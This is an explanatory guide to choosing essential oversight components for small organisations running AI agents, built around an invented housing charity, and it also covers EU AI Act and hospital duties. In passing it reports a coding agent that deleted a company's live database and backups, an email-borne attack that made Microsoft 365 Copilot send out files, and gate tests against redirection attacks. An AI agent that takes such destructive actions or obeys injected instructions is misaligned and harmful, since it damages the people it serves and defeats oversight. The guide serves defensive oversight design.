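# Minimum viable AI oversight: choosing the essential monitoring components when resources are limited

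## What an oversight system is made of, and why small deployers cannot run all of it

Minimum viable AI oversight is the smallest set of safeguards that lets an organisation run an AI system and still keep specific promises about what the system will not do, what problems staff will notice and what they can put right. It concerns deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, rather than the providers that build or host it. A large bank may be able to afford most of the safeguards in official guidance, but a charity or a small clinic usually has to choose among them.

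Much of the difficulty comes from AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them take actions such as sending messages, changing records and moving money. An agent can combine its tools in more ways than anyone can list in advance, and testing long sequences of actions costs far more than testing single answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that most deployers cannot afford reliable test coverage. Somebody therefore has to monitor the agent as it works to catch whatever the tests miss.

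In an invented example, a housing-advice charity uses an AI agent, hosted on the provider's servers, to answer email, update case records and issue small emergency payments. The agent handles 700 tasks a week. Staff can spare four hours a week to oversee it, enough to review 60 tasks at four minutes each. The charity has no machine-learning engineer.

The charity and its figures are fictional, but its position is common. UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026), an article on a survey of British charities, reports that 79% of organisations now use AI routinely. The survey drew 807 responses, 71% of them from small charities. BHP (2026), an accountancy firm, reports from the same survey that 56% see limited skills and technical expertise as a barrier to progress with AI, and ICAEW's *Bridging the gap* reports that 51% have no formal AI policy. Routine use may only mean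 drafting letters with a chatbot, so these figures don't show how many charities run agents that can make payments.

### Five jobs and the components that do them

Oversight of a deployed AI system consists of five jobs: limit what the system can do, detect its failures, stop it, reconstruct what happened, and correct the damage and the cause.

Other writers define oversight differently. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the event. By their definitions, limiting and stopping are control, and the other three jobs are mostly oversight. A small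 deployer pays for all five out of one budget, so it makes sense to plan them together. Manheim and Homewood also point out that detection prevents harm only if it triggers a control, so an alert to someone who cannot halt the agent will not protect that afternoon's payments.

Each job has its usual components, the separate parts from which a deployer assembles an oversight system.

| Job | Component | What it does |
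|---|---|---|
| Limit | Access limits | Restrict, from outside the AI model, what it can reach or do; a spending cap is one example |
| Limit | Human approval | Holds a proposed action until a person confirms it |
| Detect | Automated monitors | Check outputs or actions by software, either before they take effect (a blocking monitor) or from the records afterwards (an after-the-fact monitor) |
| Detect | Sample review | Has a person read a selection of finished cases |
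| Stop | Stop control | Halts the agent and cuts off its access |
| Reconstruct | Logs | Record what the agent received, did and changed, and when |
| Correct | Incident handling | Gives a named person a procedure for undoing damage, telling those affected and fixing the cause |

The borders are loose. A blocking monitor limits as well as detects, and sample review is impossible without logs to read.

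Official lists are much longer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies, recommends roughly a hundred practices, about sixty of them for the vendors and operators who deploy and run agents. The practices range from least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions its task requires) to running several independent monitoring systems that check one another. The agencies say rigorous monitoring and human oversight are "not optional safeguards", but they list the practices without suggesting an order in which an organisation with limited resources might adopt them.

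The phrase "human in the loop", common in such guidance, can refer to several different components. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several positions for a person, including approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of actions, inspecting the finished product and investigating an incident. These differ in the information available to the person, the delay and the workload. Someone who approves a plan in outline cannot catch a wrong figure in a later step. Watching every step would make the figure visible, but the person may still miss it among hundreds of steps. The charity could put its four hours into any of these positions, with quite different results.

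Correction also has limits. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian government standard, calls for kill switches and rollback to the last known safe state. Rollback works for a case record with a saved earlier version, but not for an email that a tenant has already acted on. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same doubt about rollback for agents whose actions are irreversible.

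### Catch rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Any component that detects failures will miss some of them and flag some acceptable cases by mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of the charity's 700 weekly tasks go wrong and an automated monitor checks all 700.

| | Real failures | Acceptable cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 8 | 69 | 77 |
| Monitor passes | 2 | 621 | 623 |
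| Total | 10 | 690 | 700 |

The catch rate is the share of real failures that the monitor flags (8 out of 10, or 80%). Technical papers often call it recall. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that the monitor flags (69 out of 690, or 10%). The base rate is the share of all cases that are real failures (10 out of 700, or about 1.4%).

The base rate of failures has a large effect on how useful the flags are. Only 8 of the 77 flagged cases are real failures, about one in ten, even though the monitor catches 80% of failures and flags only 10% of acceptable cases. If 100 of the 700 tasks went wrong, the same monitor would flag 80 real failures and 60 acceptable cases, so more than half of its flags would be right. A deployer therefore learns little about how many flags will be worth reading from a vendor's results on a test set that is half failures. Reviewing 77 flags at four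 minutes each would also take just over five hours, and the charity has four.

In live operation the deployer sees only the right-hand column. Staff know that the monitor passed 623 cases, but they don't know that two of them were failures unless somebody checks them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists late, expensive or unobtainable labels for live cases as a common barrier to monitoring. A deployer therefore has to use staff time to measure its monitor's catch rate.

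### Computing cost, response time and expertise

Some research on how people oversee agents comes from workplaces where cost is a minor concern. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines 17 software developers, 12 of them at one technology company, and finds that monetary and computing costs had little effect on their oversight decisions. Small deployers are short of three things that most of those developers had plenty of.

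Automated monitors and logs take computing power to run. A monitor that uses a language model adds another model call to every task it checks, and logs grow with each step the agent takes. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool use, keeping and processing the records becomes impractical, and other companies hold some of the data and do not share it. More logging may not help much either, since the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agent logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes meaningful information hard to extract. Access limits and stop controls need much less computing power. For example, a payment system can refuse a sum above a cap without calling a model.

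Oversight can make people wait, or it can come too late to prevent harm. Blocking monitors and human approval cause delays. If the charity's staff did all their reviewing on one day a week, a tenant could wait six days for an emergency payment. After-the-fact monitors and sample review avoid this delay, but they may find a problem only after the damage can't be undone. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it, and Meta has many engineers. A stop control is also too late if no one is on duty to use it. Manheim and Homewood regard real-time human oversight as unworkable for systems that act faster than people can follow, which leaves limits set in advance.

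Human approval, sample review and incident handling depend most directly on expertise and experts' time. Automated monitors also depend on them, because someone has to choose the monitors, set their thresholds and notice when they stop working. One participant in workshops held by Rao and colleagues warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Manheim and Homewood observe that extra review makes up for ordinary human slips but does not help when reviewers lack the understanding to recognise a given kind of failure.

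The charity's caseworkers can tell when an email misstates a tenant's rights, which few machine-learning engineers could do, but they have four hours a week. Nobody on the staff can judge whether a monitor's threshold makes sense, and more hours would not change that. Buying a finished product may not fill the gap. In ITPro's *The hidden cost of AI is now governance*, David Menninger of the research firm ISG reports that, of more than two dozen vendors, fewer than half met his firm's criteria for human review and only a third fully met those for evaluating agents.

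Having people review all 700 tasks would take the charity almost 47 hours a week, more than a full-time post. *Regulating AI Agents* makes the general point that oversight can cost enough to undermine the reason for using an agent.

### Minimum viable governance and tiering by risk

*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a 2026 management research briefing by Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, defines minimum viable governance as "the least amount of governance required to manage risk effectively" while leaving the organisation able to find and take opportunities. The briefing places this minimum between a ceiling, above which governance impedes innovation more than it reduces risk, and a floor, below which the organisation faces unacceptable risk. Signs of too much governance are slower decisions and staff who turn to unauthorised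 AI tools. Signs of too little are rising incidents or gaps in the audit trail.

Their main case shows what happens when oversight goes above the ceiling. A financial services firm they call FinCo spent close to a year on a comprehensive AI policy that was out of date by the time it was finished. A low-risk prototype agent that used no sensitive data waited six months for approval. Employees needed two sign-offs to use an in-house chatbot that the firm had built for safe experiments, and frustrated teams went back to unsanctioned tools. The evidence comes from an in-depth study of this one firm, based on interviews with 17 of its leaders, and from the centre's earlier research, so it illustrates the ceiling better than it shows where the ceiling is.

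For a small deployer, the framework is useful mainly as a way of thinking. It covers a whole organisation's principles, policies, people, processes and platforms, but does not specify which monitoring components to keep. Its warning signs for the floor also depend on having some working detection. A charity that dropped its monitors and its sample review might record fewer incidents because nobody was looking for them.

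Srikumar and Nguyen argue that engineering budgets, rather than risk, currently decide what enterprises monitor. They compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors instead of the severity of the illness. They cite no survey for the claim, but it fits what participants told Rao and colleagues, that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost.

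Their remedy is to tier monitoring by risk, recording what matters at a sensible level of detail and watching high-stakes deployments much more closely than the rest. An agent that summarises meeting notes does not need the scrutiny of one that runs compliance checks on loans. They point to cybersecurity, where defenders had too much network traffic to log in full, so they logged a small sample and concentrated on where the risk was. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a similar scheme in one highly regulated organisation. High-risk projects go to a committee, medium-risk ones run on platforms with preset controls, and low-risk ones proceed with approved tools. The organisation later checks whether a project's risk has changed.

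A deployer that constrains its agent tightly still needs some monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that relying on constraints alone assumes you can predict the failures, and that monitoring exists for the ones you can't. This slightly overstates the case, since a weekly spending cap limits the charity's losses even from payment errors that nobody foresaw. But the cap won't stop a payment to the wrong tenant that falls within the limit, or bad advice in an email. For those failures, the charity needs some way to review what the agent has done.

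Tiering between deployments does not help an organisation that has only one. The charity would have to tier by action, treating payments, record changes and emails differently even though the same agent handles them all. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly advises operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The amount of money at stake would be a poor guide on its own, because an email that gives the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction could harm a tenant far more than a mistaken payment would harm the charity.

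## How to state what the oversight must guarantee

Whether the charity can do without its sample review depends on what the review is for. The review can't prevent a payment to the wrong account, because the money has gone before anyone reads the file, but it may be the only component that can detect when the agent has started to garble case records. A component is therefore essential only in relation to a guarantee, meaning a testable statement of what the oversight will prevent, detect or allow staff to reconstruct, with a limit and a time.

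Spacecraft engineers have a similar problem when they decide how much fault protection to build. Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues point out in *Fault Management Metrics* that engineers must name the goal that failures would threaten before they can assess a detector's coverage (the share of those failures it could detect in theory). People who recommend human oversight of AI often skip this step and, as Gaube and colleagues note, typically don't say what the oversight should entail.

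The statement "a human oversees the system" gives the charity no reason to keep any particular component, because no test could show it to be false. If the agent sent £900 to a stranger while a human was overseeing it, the statement would still be true. It would also be true if the charity deleted its logs, switched off its monitor and cut the review to five minutes a month.

### Listing and rating the harms

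The list should consist of harmful outcomes rather than their causes. A hidden instruction in an incoming email, a misread figure and a duplicated request can all lead to the same wrong payment, and one limit on payments may deal with all three. Johnson and colleagues group failures by their effects for the same reason. Engineers on NASA's Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, identified more than 16,000 ways something could fail, but these produced only about 1,300 scenarios that could lose the mission. The engineers could reduce those to just over 100 cases for analysis. A charity's list might have a dozen entries, drawn from caseworkers' experience and past complaints.

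The next step is to rate each outcome. A framework from September 2025, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, uses three factors to judge how much failure detection an agent needs:

- Stakes are how serious a failure could be. Handling sensitive personal data and performing tasks that affect someone's health or wellbeing are high-stakes; scheduling and summarising are low.
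- Reversibility is how easily someone can correct the failure. The framework's examples of irreversible actions are starting a financial transaction, deleting or overwriting data, and sending a communication. Work in a test environment is reversible.
- Affordances are what the system's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses and chains its own tools, or remembers things between sessions, can fail in more ways than one with a fixed workflow.

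The charity can set priorities better by applying the framework to each harm separately than to the agent as a whole. The agent handles sensitive data, moves money, overwrites records and sends email, so as a whole it rates as high-stakes and irreversible in almost every respect. It also helps to estimate the time to harm, which is the time between a wrong action and the point at which nobody can undo the damage. All the entries below are invented.

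| Harm | Stakes | Can staff undo it? | What lets the agent cause it | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment is too large or goes to the wrong account | High | No, once the money arrives | It can start payments | 10 seconds |
| An email gives a wrong date for contesting an eviction | High | Yes, until the real date passes | It sends email without approval | 4 days |
| A case record contains a wrong entry | Moderate | Yes, from saved versions | It can edit records | 14 days |
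| A reply to a general enquiry is clumsy or incomplete | Low | Yes, with a second email | It sends email without approval | No clear limit |

A real list would be longer and would include disclosing a tenant's personal data, which brings legal duties of its own.

The times are the shortest plausible ones, because an average would leave the most urgent cases unprotected. Tenants advised by email have at least four days left, since the charity asks people with more urgent cases to phone. A caseworker relies on the record at the tenant's next appointment, which is at least fourteen days later.

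Staff should test the "undo" column before they trust it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with its backups. The OECD incident-database entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. According to the company's account in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the hosting service let a single call erase, without confirmation, the storage volume that held both the live data and the backups. Anyone who knew only that backups existed would have rated the deletion reversible.

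### Three kinds of guarantee

For each harm on the list, the charity can promise one of three things.

A prevention guarantee means that the harmful action never takes effect. This gives the most protection, but it needs a check before the action, and the check will sometimes delay harmless actions.

Under a detection guarantee, the action may take effect, but staff find and correct it within a set time. The guarantee can cover individual failures or a pattern of them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which reviews results over days or weeks to prevent future harm. A charity that can read only some of its case records can promise to notice when many are wrong, but not to find every wrong one.

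A reconstruction guarantee means that staff can find out afterwards what the agent did and whom it affected. The charity can't undo the original damage, but it can tell those people, compensate them and fix the cause. This guarantee requires little more than good logs and someone who can read them.

### The timing condition

The time to harm largely settles which kind of guarantee a harm needs. Johnson and colleagues describe the response to a failure as a race against the failure's effects, and they count every stage from detection to the completed response. For a deployer, detection works as protection only if

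*time to detect + time to deliver the alert + time to decide + time to stop or correct < time to harm*

Each term should be the longest time the charity expects. If staff review records every Monday, the time to detect is seven days, because the agent may make a mistake just after a review ends. The table applies the condition to the charity's three more serious harms, again with invented times.

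| Stage | Payment, with an after-the-fact monitor | Eviction date, with a review every working morning | Case record, with a weekly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 seconds | 3 days (over a weekend) | 7 days |
| Deliver the alert | 5 seconds | None: the reviewer finds it | None: the reviewer finds it |
| Decide | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Stop or correct | 1 minute | 6 hours to reach the tenant | 3 days to find and restore similar errors |
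| Total | About 11 minutes | About 3 days 7 hours | 11 days |
| Time to harm | 10 seconds | 4 days | 14 days |
| In time? | No | Yes | Yes |

The charity has to check a payment before it takes effect, because even a monitor that detected a bad payment instantly might not stop it in time. The person's ten minutes would be far too long, and the money might leave before an automatic response had processed the alert. A blocking check holds the payment, so the ten seconds don't start until the check has passed. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so it also needed a check before it took effect.

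The charity does not need to catch a wrong case record immediately. A weekly review leaves three days to spare, but a monthly one would be too late.

The limit in the eviction column is harder to meet than it looks, because an email sent on the Friday before a bank holiday Monday waits until Tuesday morning, which is already four days. The charity would need someone to read those emails on the holiday, or a rule that holds them during long weekends.

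### What a check can enforce before an action

A deployer that needs prevention must also know whether any check could provide it. Computer scientists have studied this question for ordinary programs since at least 2000, when Fred Schneider showed that a monitor watching a program step by step can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule, such as "never pay more than £150", for which every violation happens at a definite step and nothing that follows can repair it.

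*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to AI agents whose actions are irreversible. Ray calls a blocking check a gate, and proves that a gate can enforce a rule perfectly, without ever blocking a permitted action, only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can detect the violating step from the actions so far and the facts available to it.

A spending cap meets both conditions. Suppose the charity allows each tenant £150 in any seven days. The gate keeps a total, *S*, of what the tenant has received in the past seven days, and allows the agent's proposed payment, *v*, only if *S* + *v* ≤ 150. If the tenant has already received £100, the gate allows a payment of at most £50. The total and the clock have to come from the payment system, because the agent could get either wrong.

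By contrast, no gate can enforce Ray's example rule, "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the gate must allow or block each payment before the confirmation could arrive. If it allows a payment that is never confirmed, it cannot reverse it. If it blocks every payment, it also blocks those that would have been confirmed. A deployer can change the rule to "no payment until someone has confirmed it", which a gate can enforce. Or it can keep the original order and have staff follow up on any payment still unconfirmed after a day, which provides a detection guarantee.

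Other rules depend on a judgement about meaning. Ray's example is a ban on emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Software can match an address against the list exactly, but it has to judge whether the text contains personal data and will sometimes be wrong, so the deployer has to trade missed violations against wrongly blocked actions. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes in which attackers tried to redirect it. A strict gate reduced the number of successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks through, too small an improvement to rule out chance. The models were small, and stronger ones may do better, but a guarantee that depends on a judgement will still need an error rate.

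The correctness of an eviction date falls into this group. The charity could work around this by blocking any email about an eviction that contains a date until a caseworker has confirmed the date. Software can check for the confirmation, though it can't tell whether the caseworker was right.

Exact rules work well in tests. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote rules in a formal language for simulated customer-service tasks and checked every proposed action against them. Unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls. Guarded agents made none, as expected, because the check refuses whatever the rules forbid. The more informative result is that task success did not change significantly when the agents received feedback on refused calls.

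In other tests, checks reduced task success more. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents often failed to find an acceptable alternative before they ran out of turns. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that in most of the settings in *The Verifier Tax*, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. In a case described in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), however, fixed checks raised task success because the blocked actions would have silently corrupted records beyond recovery. The effect seems to depend on what the agent can do after a refusal. For the charity, a refused payment may leave a tenant without heating, so every refusal should go to a caseworker.

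Writing the rule correctly may be harder than enforcing it. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models preserved the meaning of plain-language requirements only 25% to 34% of the time when translating them into a formal planning language. They rate the certainty of the evidence for most of their main claims as very low, so the exact figures may change. A small deployer can mostly avoid the problem by choosing rules simple enough to enter as settings in its payment or email system, then trying to break them.

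### The charity's four guarantees

The charity can now replace its vague statements with four guarantees. The people and figures are invented.

| Vague version | Guarantee | Deadline | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have appropriate controls on payments" | In any seven days the agent pays no tenant more than £150 and pays out no more than £2,000 in total. It pays only into accounts that a caseworker has confirmed. | Before the money moves | Moira Bell, finance officer |
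| "Staff monitor the agent's advice" | Staff find at least 90% of emails that give a wrong date for contesting an eviction, and tell the tenant the right date. | Within 4 days of the email | Tom Adeyemi, senior caseworker |
| "Staff regularly review case records" | If 10% or more of a week's record changes are wrong, staff have at least a 95% chance of noticing, and they restore the wrong entries they then trace. | Within 14 days of the change | Ruth Pryce, casework manager |
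| "A human oversees the system" | When anyone reports a fault of any kind, staff halt the agent. They can then list what it received, did and changed in every affected task from the past 90 days. | Halt within 15 minutes in office hours; list within 2 working days | Alan Marsh, director |

A test could show that any of these guarantees isn't being met. Moira Bell can attempt a payment of £151, or one to an unconfirmed account, and see whether it goes through. Alan Marsh can pick a task from two months ago and ask for its history. Tom Adeyemi's test is harder because he has to know about wrong dates that the reviewers missed. The percentages in Ruth Pryce's guarantee determine how many records staff must read.

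By choosing 90%, the charity accepts some harm: if the agent gives ten wrong eviction dates in a year, about one of those tenants may not hear in time. The trustees should see this example before they agree to the figure. They could instead hold every such email until a caseworker confirms the date, but tenants would then wait up to three days for a reply while their time to contest the eviction ran down. Both options take the same staff time. About 20 emails a week give an eviction date, and at four minutes each they take 80 minutes of the charity's four hours.

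The payment limits apply to any seven-day period rather than a calendar week because a limit that reset at midnight on Sunday would let a faulty agent spend £2,000 on Sunday evening and another £2,000 on Monday morning.

Each guarantee needs one owner. When Gaube and colleagues tested an oversight documentation template on a hiring system, they found a risk that it would be unclear which of two people, both titled overseer, was responsible. The owner also needs the power to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Tom Adeyemi should be able to halt the agent without asking Alan Marsh first, and someone else needs the same power when Adeyemi is on leave.

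The fourth harm on the list, a clumsy reply to a general enquiry, has no guarantee of its own. The charity accepts that risk and records the decision.

### Harms that nobody listed

The main weakness of this method is that it starts from a list that will be incomplete. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker use an email to make the assistant send out a user's sensitive files without the user clicking on anything. They point out that failures like this got past safety testing at large companies. A charity with no engineer will miss more failures than those companies did.

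Because the list consists of outcomes, the guarantees often cover a listed harm even when its cause is unforeseen, as the spending cap does, but they may not cover an unforeseen harm. For example, if an out-of-office message sets the agent replying in a loop and the agent sends a tenant 300 emails overnight, none of the first three guarantees applies.

Two kinds of guarantee can still cover such a case. One is a limit on quantity or reach that holds whatever the agent is trying to do, such as a maximum number of emails per day or a fixed set of systems it can open. The charity has such a limit for money but not for email. The other is a guarantee that staff can halt the agent and reconstruct what it did. The charity's fourth guarantee provides this for faults "of any kind" so that it includes cases like this one. This process starts only when somebody reports a problem, so if the loop begins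 at midnight, the tenant may have all 300 emails before the office opens. But staff can then stop the agent, see who else received repeated messages and apologise to them.

A deployer can also look for unusual behaviour. Johnson and colleagues call this anomaly detection and say its main purpose is to find failures that nobody predicted. It needs data on normal behaviour, and because it targets unpredicted failures, nobody can measure its catch rate against a list of known ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tests lightweight monitors that learned only from runs without failures. They caught 71% of failures, including loops and repeated tool errors, at a false alarm rate of 5%. If those rates held at the charity, with 10 failures in 700 tasks, staff would get about 42 flags a week, only 7 of them real. Reading them would take almost three hours, which together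 with the eviction emails is more than the four hours available. The monitors might also miss an email that gave the wrong eviction date during an otherwise ordinary task.

A person reading a sample of finished tasks may notice things that no monitor was built to find, if the instructions allow it. If the review form covers only whether the dates and amounts are right, the reviewer may pass an email that is accurate but cruel. The charity can add an open question about whether anything else looks wrong. It shouldn't state a catch rate for that question, because it can't count the kinds of harm it hasn't imagined.

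## Legal and sector duties that a small deployer cannot drop

A deployer chooses its own guarantees, but some components may be compulsory whether or not a guarantee depends on them. A law might require the charity to keep logs, for example, even if it could show that all four of its guarantees held without them. It makes sense to list these duties before deciding which components to cut.

The duties vary by country, sector and use. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a useful main example because it assigns oversight duties article by article. Hospitals in the United States rely much more on voluntary guidance.

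### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Most of the Act's oversight duties concern high-risk systems. These include safety-related AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits (Annex III).

The duties also depend on whether an organisation is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

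Articles 12, 14, 72 and 73 mainly bind providers, but Article 26 gives deployers a duty related to each (European Commission, *Article 26*).

| Subject | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty under Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically (Article 12) | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Assign overseers with the competence, training, authority and support they need |
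| Monitoring in use | Collect and review experience from the system's use (Article 72) | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and pass on relevant information |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities, normally within 15 days at most (Article 73) | Tell the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities |

The definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a benefits system that discriminated against applicants could cause one without physically injuring anyone. If the deployer can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead.

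Deployers must also suspend a high-risk system, and inform the provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In practice, this means they need a way to stop the system. They must also tell people if an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

Article 26 sets no catch rate, sample size or number of staff hours. Deployers can organise their own resources, but they must carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. If the instructions require a person to confirm every decision, a deployer can't substitute a weekly sample. A small organisation should read the instructions before it buys the system, since it may not have the staff to follow them. Following them also doesn't guarantee that the overseers will catch errors.

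### The July 2026 amendments and relief for small firms

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems and most of the duties attached to them, including Articles 12, 14 and 26. Their start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. The EU gave late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as its main reasons.

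The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rule that defines those systems, so the two articles probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A charity using a hosted agent can't rely much on this exemption, because the provider may redesign the agent at any time.

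Most of the relief for small firms applies to them as providers. They may use a simplified form for technical documentation, and those without partner or linked companies may simplify the required quality management system. Until July, only firms in the smallest category could simplify that system.

Deployers get less:

- For small firms, the maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover.
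- All deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights. They will get a questionnaire template, and can reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment.

Charities may not qualify for the relief reserved for small firms. The EU's definition of a small firm covers organisations engaged in economic activity, whatever their legal form, but free advice funded by donations may not count as economic activity.

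The Omnibus left Article 26 unchanged, with no exemption for small organisations. A charity with five employees that deploys a high-risk system must still name competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs for six months.

### What hospitals should require

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes clinicians and companies, issued guidance on AI. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), the guidance's core recommendations include a governance committee drawn from several disciplines, validation on local patients and workflows before deployment, and continuous monitoring afterwards. Many of the details are left to each organisation.

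Monitoring should match the risk and the setting. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a tool and evaluated bias, and whether they can validate the tool locally. A hospital may build its own monitoring or contract for it, but should identify who is responsible for monitoring locally.

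Local validation matters because a vendor's figures may not hold at the deployer's own site. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a chapter of a handbook for academic medical centres, describes a widely used sepsis prediction model. The vendor reported an AUC of about 0.76 to 0.83. (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients who develop a condition above those who don't; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.) When researchers at Michigan Medicine tested the model on their own patients, they measured 0.63. Hundreds of health systems had already installed the model when the researchers published this result.

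A small clinic probably couldn't run such a study. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit organisation, offers a more modest minimum in IHI's *AI Monitoring*, based on discussions among health-care leaders. It advises health systems to require:

- monitoring at a fixed interval
- named metrics in a specified format
- thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep using the tool.

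This minimum allows for the manual audits and periodic reviews that most organisations still rely on. A clinic could write all of it into a vendor contract, but someone at the clinic would still have to choose useful metrics. IHI describes a model for predicting hospital readmissions that had an acceptable AUC, yet most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted. Staff soon learn to ignore such alerts. For generative AI, where standard metrics fit poorly, IHI asks teams to define how they will monitor the tool and not to settle for "vague assurances" that they will.

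None of this guidance is binding. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the joint document as voluntary. The certification programme planned to follow it will also be voluntary, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission CHAI Release Initial Guidance AI Healthcare*. Hospitals may still treat the document as a sign of what their accreditor will expect later.

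*Evaluation and Monitoring* cites a US federal rule, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, that requires health systems to identify and mitigate discrimination in their use of clinical decision tools. The handbook concludes that health systems must monitor a tool's performance for different demographic groups. Such monitoring may be the most practical way to comply, but the duty to identify discrimination does not by itself require that method. A small hospital should take legal advice before deciding whether to build it.

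The European Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act include software that prioritises emergency patients without making a clinical assessment. A hospital using such software would have the duties in Article 26 of the Act from December 2027.

### What a contract can cover

A deployer does not need a contract to make the provider of a high-risk system responsible for Articles 12, 14, 72 and 73. It may need one to get much practical benefit from them. A small deployer should ask for:

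- access to the logs, and a retention period long enough for its own guarantees
- written instructions for human oversight, with an estimate of the staff time they require
- a contact who will respond to incidents, and advance notice of significant changes to the system
- a clear statement of the uses for which the provider sells the system.

Article 26's log clause covers only logs under the deployer's control, which is especially important for hosted systems. If the provider held all the charity's logs and deleted them after 30 days, the charity might not be in breach, but it couldn't meet its own guarantee to reconstruct any task from the past 90 days.

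The deployer can pay another company to do some of the work, such as reading samples or watching for alerts, but the deployer remains legally responsible for assigning competent overseers, monitoring the system, suspending it when necessary and informing the people affected. A contract might let the deployer recover money from a contractor that misses a serious incident, but it would not transfer those duties.

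The statement of permitted uses can determine whether the organisation is only a deployer. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that an organisation that puts a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT to a high-risk use determines the tool's purpose and may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. It would then have to prepare technical documentation, run a quality management system and complete a formal assessment of the system's compliance with the Act, which a charity with no engineer could hardly do.

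The original provider would normally have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. Under the amended Article 25, however, it does not have to if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A charity that overlooked such a clause could take on a provider's duties without any right to the information it needed to fulfil them.

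### Whether the charity's agent is high-risk

The AI Act doesn't apply to the invented British charity if all the tenants it advises are in Britain. But the Act covers organisations outside the EU when people use their systems' output in the EU. Suppose the charity also advises tenants in Ireland.

The most relevant entry in Annex III is point 5(a), which covers systems used "by public authorities or on behalf of public authorities" to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant or withdraw it (European Union, 2024). The classification therefore depends largely on whose money the agent pays out. Emergency payments from the charity's own donations probably fall outside point 5(a). If the charity ran a hardship fund for an Irish council, and the agent decided who received a payment, the system would probably be high-risk.

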